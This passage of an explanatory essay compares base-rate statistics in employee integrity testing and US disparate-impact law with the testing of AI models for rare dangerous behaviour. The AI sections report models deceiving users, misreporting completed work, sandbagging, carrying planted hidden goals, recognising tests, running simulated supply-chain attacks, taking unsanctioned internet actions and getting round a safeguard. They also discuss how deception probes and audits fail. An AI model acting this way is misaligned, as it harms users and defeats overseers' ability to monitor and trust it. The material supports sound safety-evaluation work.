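Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers in each group steal, and that the integrity test flags 80 of the thieves and 180 of the honest workers in each. The firm catches 40 percent of the thieves in group A and 20 percent in group B, whatever their test scores. The test is equally accurate for both groups, but the records look quite different:

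| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who steal | 100 | 100 |
| Workers caught stealing | 40 | 20 |
| Workers flagged | 260 | 260 |
| Flagged workers who steal | 80 (31%) | 80 (31%) |
| Flagged workers caught stealing | 32 (12%) | 16 (6%) |

A researcher with only the records would wrongly conclude that group A steals twice as much and that a failing score means twice as much for its members. If the employer therefore treated group A's failing scores more severely, it would create a real inequality between groups that behave the same way.

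Unequal surveillance can also distort a personality-based test if its publisher chose questions that correlate with recorded misconduct. If the firm catches a larger share of group A's thieves, a question that group A tends to answer differently may correlate with recorded theft even though it has nothing to do with honesty. The resulting test would fail more people from group A, and it would appear to work when checked against the same records.

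Supervisors' ratings have a related weakness in that they cannot show by themselves how much of a gap between groups comes from the work and how much from the raters. Several reviews put the average gap in rated job performance between white and black workers at 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations. Checking for equal error rates or equal predictive value requires knowing who misbehaved. The four-fifths rule reveals little, but one of its advantages is that it requires only pass rates.

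### What Title VII requires of employers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court applied it to unintended disparities in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for entry to its best-paid departments. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reports that white employees were almost ten times as likely as black employees to meet the requirement. The Court held that an employer could not use such a requirement unless business necessity justified it.

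Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, describes how a case proceeds:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the job and is "consistent with business necessity".
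3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A claim about race against an overt integrity test would probably fail at step 1, because racial differences in scores are trivial. A claim by men against a firm with a very strict cutoff might pass that step. The firm would then need evidence that the test relates to the job, which under the EEOC's Guidelines normally means a validation study. Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass–fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by score. This could be a problem for integrity tests, which keep out more dishonest people when employers use them for ranking.

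### The federal retreat since April 2025

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, including under Title VII. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), argues that this liability all but forces employers to consider race and seek racial balance. It also told the EEOC and the Attorney General to review pending cases.

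The EEOC then planned, by 30 September 2025, to close almost all charges that alleged only disparate impact. According to Paretti, it was expected to send those who had filed them letters allowing them to sue on their own. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* reports that the agency also began withdrawing from lawsuits it had started, and that plaintiffs continued some of them without it. In October 2025 one claimant sued the EEOC, arguing that the law requires it to investigate such charges.

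In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, even when the employer probably did not intend to discriminate. In its view, a disparity should matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The opinion uses a case from New Haven, Connecticut, to show the pressure on employers. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, so the city had to either keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim or discard them because of race. It discarded them, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that doing so violated Title VII.

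The opinion would make all three steps easier for employers. They would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that ordinary selection procedures are related to the job. The Justice Department's summary gives aptitude tests and criminal-background checks as examples. Integrity tests would presumably qualify too, since even weak evidence of validity would give an employer a rational reason to use one. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

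The opinion states the executive branch's position and does not change Title VII, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out. Courts can reject that position, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The opinion's reading also faces a substantial objection, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute and required employers to show business necessity. The Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion on that point with plaintiffs in 1989, and Congress reversed the rule two years later.

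The EEOC may soon withdraw the parts of the Guidelines that explain how to identify adverse impact and validate a test. It sent the White House a final rule to do so on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency planned to complete the rule in November, with effect from January 2027. Employers' current obligations generally remain in place until a final rule takes effect. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that employers would still be liable if they could not justify a test with a disparate impact, but would lose the federal instructions that give them a recognised way to do so.

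Other changes could reduce the data available for detecting adverse impact. In November 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). Those reports cover employees, but a separate plan would remove the Guidelines' requirement to keep records on applicants. Without applicant records, neither the employer nor a rejected applicant could easily calculate a ratio of selection rates.

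### State rules on automated hiring

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Illinois prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect, and from June 2027 its law will expressly cover disparate impact in employment more broadly. New Jersey has adopted rules on disparate impact that address automated employment decision tools. Fourteen state attorneys general have said in joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable.

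The rules on artificial intelligence may not cover an integrity questionnaire with a fixed scoring key, but they probably cover software that learns from past employees' records which answers predict dismissal. New Jersey's rules cover disparate impact in general as well as automated tools, so they are relevant to both. The federal government could still challenge some of the state rules. The April 2025 order directed the Attorney General to look for grounds to override state disparate-impact laws, and a December 2025 order asserted federal authority over state regulation of AI.

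## Testing AI systems for rare dangerous behaviour

AI developers also test language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, for rare and harmful conduct such as deceiving users or breaking into computers without permission. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email or a command line. The arithmetic of flags and false positives is the same as in hiring, but "base rate" can mean two things for AI.

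### Dangerous models and dangerous runs

The base rate could be the share of models that have a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users whenever that helps to finish a task. This corresponds to the share of applicants who are dishonest. The base rate could also be the share of one model's runs (complete attempts at a task) in which it does something dangerous, which corresponds to the share of a cashier's shifts in which he steals.

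Nobody has a good estimate of the share of AI models that have a disposition to rare dangerous behaviour. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so there are few to count. Suppose researchers knew for certain that none of nine leading models had the disposition. If 28 percent of all such models had it, a group of nine would still be free of it about 5 percent of the time, so even this knowledge could not rule out a base rate of 28 percent. The models also resemble one another in their design and training data, so nine of them provide less information than nine independent cases would.

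The share also depends on the definition. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as taking actions that are out of scope. With that definition the base rate among the models tested is 100 percent, so sorting them into cheats and non-cheats would not distinguish between them.

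The share of runs in which a model acts dangerously is much easier to measure. A developer can run the same model thousands of times, keep a complete record and count the dangerous acts. However, the result applies only to the kind of task tested, because the model may behave differently in other settings.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no dangerous act. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

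(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a test of 1,000 runs finds no dangerous acts, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is about 0.3 percent, so there could still be about 3,000 dangerous acts in a million runs. For any large number of runs *n*, this limit is close to 3 / *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a dangerous act | Upper limit on the rate | Acts this would allow in a million runs |
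|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but a clean test is weak evidence of this. If a model acts dangerously in one run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss this behaviour 90 percent of the time, and the developer should expect about 100 dangerous acts in the first million runs after release.

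The limit can also be too low. If the 1,000 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer effectively has ten observations and the limit is 26 percent. If the runs are independent but the developer notices only half of the dangerous acts, the limit doubles to 0.6 percent. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the testing of its leading model, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

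### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Counting only dangerous acts wastes information, because some harmless answers come closer to being harmful than others. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply with the same request once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest such probability among many more queries than they tested.

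The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
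4. Extend the line to *S* = 1 / *n* to forecast the worst score among *n* queries, then convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 100,000 would then have an exponent of about 1.8, or a probability of 1.7 percent. A user who sent that query 60 times would probably get the harmful answer at least once, although a developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

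Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). It also underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who underestimates the risk is more likely to release the model.

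Many unlikely failures can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 99.3 percent. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell-curve method.

A further experiment is closer to a test of disposition. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model to make it, for example, a health assistant. They had the model choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had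 made the bad choice more likely than not. The errors there were 14 and 18 points.

These results come from Anthropic's 2024 models and from forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained, whereas a popular service handles billions. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that none of the test queries resembles, the ten highest scores provide no information about it.

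### Probes for deception

A developer can also keep checking after release by running a detector on the model's answers. One kind of detector uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that converts these numbers into a score for, say, deception. Running a probe takes far less compute than having another language model read every answer.

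Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential probe in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and retest in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To train it, Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then fed it the same simple factual sentence in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the…", as its own reply. They trained the probe to tell from the activations whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive. They left out the end of each sentence so that the probe could not simply learn to recognise true statements.

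The original probe did well on quite different material, such as cases of a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its accuracy index, the measure the National Research Council used for the polygraph, was above 0.96. But the probe sometimes flagged honest answers, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the design to ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The index averaged 0.69. It was 0.98 where the model was explicitly told to lie, 0.52 where it underperformed on purpose, and 0.37 where it was pressured to deny facts it knew. An index below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Choosing the best training instructions for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers chose them after seeing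 the results. Some of the gap from the original study may be due to the smaller model.

Such failures can occur because a probe responds to the instruction to deceive instead of the act. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes it examined detected that a model had been prompted to deceive, whether or not it then deceived anyone. If the base rate is the share of answers that are deceptive, a flag on a truthful answer given under such a prompt is a false positive. Someone looking for deceptive intentions would count the same flag as correct.

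Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. In one test, agents had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. The best probe separated the harmful steps from the innocent ones with an index of 0.987, slightly better than the 0.977 of the best language model that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one of them did have it. They used the same words, so only their activations could distinguish the lies from the honest denials. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

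Hollinsworth and colleagues say that models rarely deceive spontaneously. To get enough examples, they used games, direct instructions to lie, and transcripts in which the assistant had already behaved badly. Sensitivity measured on these elicited lies may not hold for spontaneous ones.

A test with a high accuracy index can still perform poorly at the strict cutoffs that rare behaviour requires. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to recognise agents that make false claims about their work. The probe's index was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9 percent of the false reports at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 56.8 percent at a rate of 2 percent. This steep jump suggests that the test included few false reports (7 and 21 out of 37 would give these percentages), which would make both figures imprecise.

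### One deceptive answer in 10,000

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. The positive predictive value is 95 / 10,094, or 0.9 percent, so more than 99 percent of the flags are wrong. The same formula applies to integrity tests, where the base rate is much higher.

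The next table adds the error rates of the two recent probes. The probes test for different kinds of deception, so the rows do not show which probe is better.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Deceptive answers flagged, of 100 | Honest answers flagged, of 999,900 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, strict cutoff | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
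| Zhang and colleagues, looser cutoff | 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.3% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | 94% | 3% | 94 | 29,997 | 0.3% |

The detector in the example is still useful for choosing which answers to read. A flagged answer is 94 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random, and by checking only the flagged answers, about 1 percent of the total, reviewers could find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But it would be a serious mistake to treat each flag as proof of deception.

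For most flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below about one in 10,500. By the limit for clean tests, showing that a detector is this good requires more than 31,000 honest answers without a single false alarm. Those answers also need very accurate labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels in their training data are wrong. If a test set had that share of errors among its "honest" answers, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 0.7 percent.

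Computer security has the same base-rate problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. If a system detects every intrusion and falsely flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it falsely flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are correct. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, it reduces the share of correct alarms from about 67 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do. He expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

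His base rate depends on counting records, and AI monitoring also requires a choice of what to count. Hollinsworth and colleagues score each step an agent takes. A low false-positive rate per step can produce a very high rate per run. If a detector flags 1 percent of innocent steps and its errors are independent, an innocent run of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of at least one flag.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

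The example used a low rate of deception. Measured rates of misbehaviour in 2026 range from almost a third of runs to less than one in a million, depending on the model and the conditions. The last column below shows how reliable a flag from the 95 percent detector would be if the detector worked equally well in each setting.

| Behaviour and setting | Rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
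| GPT-6 Astra completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 29.2% of runs | 98% |
| Agents take unsanctioned action on the live internet in an AISI cyber test | 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra receives a serious flag in simulated tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.06%) | 6% |
| Claude models cause an incident on the open internet, among transcripts reviewed | 4 per 9.2 million | 0.004% |

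The highest rate comes from AISI's September 2026 test of supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks less often, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did. The strength of the GPT-5.5 result depends on the number of runs, since even 100 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true rate of 3 percent.

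AISI tested Astra before its release, with no live systems at risk and with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Some of the 29.2 percent may therefore reflect unclear instructions. But Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

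AISI was testing several models on one cybersecurity challenge, with internet access, when agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, so the pooled rate of 8.2 percent is not a good estimate for any one model. The other two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its cyber classifiers.

Astra's results look very different on a broader range of work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation with 54,218 tasks. In 34 runs, or about one task in 1,600, Astra's behaviour was flagged at the third severity level or above. The flagged behaviour included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. At a rate this low, a detector's errors matter a great deal, because a false-positive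 rate of 0.06 percent would produce about as many flags even if the model did nothing wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags in the same simulation, about twice as many as Astra, and OpenAI says its evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In AISI's test, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. These results are compatible because a model can break rules less often in general and still be more dangerous in one kind of situation, so the two models cannot be ranked by a single rate.

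The lowest figure in the table comes from Anthropic's search of its own records. After learning of four incidents in which Claude models had acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a group of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is limited evidence of sensitivity, because a review that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6 percent of the time. The low rate also reflects a lack of opportunity. In all four cases, a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, though they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

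Milder forms of dishonesty can appear in everyday tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 477 simulated errands, such as returning a purchase or tidying a mailbox, under pressure from failing tools, usage limits or competing instructions. They counted an agent as deceptive if its report materially misled the user, whatever its intention. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, judged the reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. In one case it used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. GPT-6 Astra had few deceptive reports, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs that received a clear verdict. Even if all 477 of Claude Opus 5's runs had been clearly judged honest, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

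In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This suggests that a rare unsanctioned attack by a newer model could do more damage. But AISI had given the models that goal, so the experiment measured what they can do when told to attack and leaves open how often they misbehave unprompted.

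The same disposition can produce a high attack rate in tempting conditions and a low one in ordinary work. Suppose that one ordinary run in 10,000 offers the kind of opportunity that AISI created, and that the model takes it 29.2 percent of the time. It will then attack in about 29 of every million ordinary runs. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs would have a 97 percent chance of finding no attacks, and a developer would need about 100,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. In AISI's simulation, nine runs would give the same chance. Testers therefore have good reason to create tempting conditions, but they also need to know how often the opportunity arises in ordinary use to estimate the attack rate there. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and making it ten times higher or lower would change the estimate by the same factor.

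## How testing an AI system differs from testing an applicant

An employer usually tests many applicants once each, while an AI developer tests a single model thousands of times before releasing it. The evidence behind the test and the consequences of its errors also differ. Some of these differences make a model easier to screen than an applicant, and others make it harder.

### Validation without known cases

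A test is harder to validate for an AI system than for a job applicant. Researchers could check how 168 people whom employers later caught stealing had scored on integrity tests, but AI developers have few or no confirmed cases of what worries them most, a hidden aim that arises unintentionally in training.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to research on detecting deception is a lack of suitable test examples. Evaluating a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and in their view the necessary ones do not yet exist. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

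One difficulty is that an AI system may make a misleading statement without planning to mislead. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to hide the bias, or just learned to use harsher wording.

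A model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from a benchmark called MASK, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the role of a secret service agent whom the president asked about a security breach. It replied that all the documents were secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Instructions may also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop that identity, so its false statements about itself may not have been lies.

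Employers have a milder version of this problem. One of the theft studies counted people disciplined for mishandling cash, some of whom may only have been careless. But in many other cases, nobody doubts that the person stole.

The clearest labels for AI come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but point out that a deceptive answer is labelled honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. Theft records have the same flaw, because uncaught thieves are classed as honest.

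The lack of known cases makes a detector's sensitivity much harder to estimate than its false-positive rate. A developer can estimate the false-positive rate from ordinary answers, because nearly all of them are honest if deception is rare. Estimating sensitivity requires deceptive answers, and without that estimate nobody knows how reassuring a pass is. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a sensitivity of 95 percent, a pass cuts the odds of deception to about a twentieth of what they were. If its sensitivity is only 20 percent, a pass cuts them to about four-fifths.

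Developers can partly avoid the problem by testing for harmful acts instead of intentions. Publishers of integrity tests made a similar change when they turned from theft to broader misconduct, which is easier to record. Smith and colleagues think harmful acts may be much easier to test for, but a detector that catches them may still miss strategic deception.

### Models trained to misbehave

Developers can also create a dangerous model on purpose to see whether testers catch it, which employers cannot do with applicants. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers earned rewards, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But with only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from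 19 to 99 percent, and the teams all examined the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the models whose training made them hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

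These success rates resemble sensitivities. Every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it was looking for one, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include benign models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team at AISI prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It flagged one of them and all three benign models. The positive predictive value was 25 percent, whereas picking models at random would have averaged 40 percent, the base rate. After another 80 person-hours, in which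 it could also retrain the models, the team had classified two of the five correctly.

The first team was trying to cause false alarms, which an ordinary developer would not do. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate. But the result shows that odd behaviour can mislead testers about a model, just as odd answers can make an honest applicant fail a screening test.

Researchers who deliberately train a bad behaviour into some AI models know for certain which models have it, whereas employers never know for certain which of their staff are dishonest. But these models may not resemble naturally dangerous ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than natural sandbaggers in one respect, because they need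 not write out any reasoning about underperforming. Smith and colleagues add that training may produce only a reflex. An employer would have similar doubts about an integrity test validated on actors whom researchers had told to steal.

### Recognising the test

Applicants know they are taking a test, and some fake their answers. But a study of real applicants already includes the effect of faking, so an employer can use its results without correcting for it separately. An AI model has to infer from the material whether it is being tested. If newer models are better at this, a test that worked on one model may not work on its successor.

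Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model questions such as whether a conversation was a real task or a test. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the accuracy index, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The index rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for agents, but they used different transcripts, so comparing the two studies does not show whether models have improved.

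These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, if the models answer honestly. Spontaneous remarks give a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

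A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and its accuracy index for telling tests from real conversations is 0.89. If its scores follow bell curves and it mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, it will recognise about 54 percent of tests. Only about 460 of 1,000 test runs then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If all 1,000 are clean, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous acts in real use is about 0.65 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if it recognised no tests. If it recognised 95 percent of tests, only 50 runs would be informative and the limit would be 6 percent.

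Faking nearly always makes applicants look more honest, but a test can make a model look either better or worse than it would in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that fails a test may therefore behave well in real use, which would make the failure a false positive. AISI's main reservation about its results for GPT-6 Astra was the possibility of such false positives.

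Unlike an employer testing an applicant, researchers testing a model can find the pattern in its activations that goes with recognising a test, weaken it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes affected behaviour relevant to safety. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

### Many runs of one model

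A developer can restart a model from the same state, change one detail of a task and compare what it does. An applicant remembers the first test and may have learned from it. Repetition also makes screening easier because it reveals behaviour too rare to appear in a single test. But 1,000 runs of one model are more like testing one applicant 1,000 times than testing 1,000 applicants. If a disposition appears only in situations the test never includes, no run will reveal it.

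Suppose that 10 percent of models like the one being tested have a dangerous disposition. In four fifths of those models, the disposition shows in one test run in 100, and in the other fifth it never shows in this kind of test. The table gives the chance that a model has the disposition after a series of clean runs. All the inputs are invented.

| Clean runs | Chance that the model is dangerous |
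|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% |

After about 1,000 runs, more of the same testing is almost useless, because nearly all the dangerous models that still pass are ones the test cannot catch. If a different method caught half of those, a clean result from it would halve the remaining risk to 1.1 percent.

The investigations by Sheshadri and colleagues show how much the method can matter. The next table compares two investigators, one that could only chat and one that also had another tool.

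| Planted behaviour | Found by chat alone | Found with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with summaries from an automated auditor |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with the same summaries |
| Scepticism about AI regulation, in one model | 1 of 16 runs | 14 of 16, with a tool that describes activations in words |

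Repeating the chat investigation 16 times on the last model nearly always produced the same failure. An extra tool can also make an investigation worse. In the second row, investigators who had the summaries relied on them too much and asked the model fewer questions of their own.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for examining activations helped with some models. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, however, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

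### The costs of the two errors

If 5 percent of applicants are dishonest and a firm hires 500 at random, it will hire about 25 dishonest people, and almost certainly between 10 and 40. Suppose instead that 500 firms all use one AI model that has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. The expected number of firms with a dangerous model is also 25, but the actual number will be either 0 or 500. An employer can therefore budget for a fairly steady loss from theft, while a developer faces a small chance of failure at every firm at once. But a developer that still controls all the copies can withdraw or repair them together, whereas an employer has to catch each thief separately.

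A wrongful rejection usually does less lasting damage to a model's prospects than to a person's. An honest applicant who is rejected loses a job and may fail the same test elsewhere. A developer that rejects a safe model loses time and sales, and its customers wait longer for a better product, but it can retrain the model and test it again. It can also use a model internally without releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public.

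The threshold rule for rejecting applicants, *R* / (*R* + *H*), applies to models too. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs a developer $200 million (*R*) and releasing a dangerous model does $10 billion of harm (*H*). The developer should then reject any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 200 / 10,200, or 2.0 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the hiring example.

If the test is 80 percent accurate and the base rate is 5 percent, as in the hiring example, a model that fails has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous and one that passes has a 1.3 percent chance. The developer should therefore reject the model that fails and release the one that passes, even though 83 percent of such rejections would be mistakes. But if the harm were $20 billion, the threshold would fall to 1.0 percent, and the developer should hold back even a model that passed. High stakes make false positives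 easier to accept, but they also mean that passing a weak test can't justify a release. Real developers don't know the base rate or the harm well enough to calculate a threshold with any confidence.

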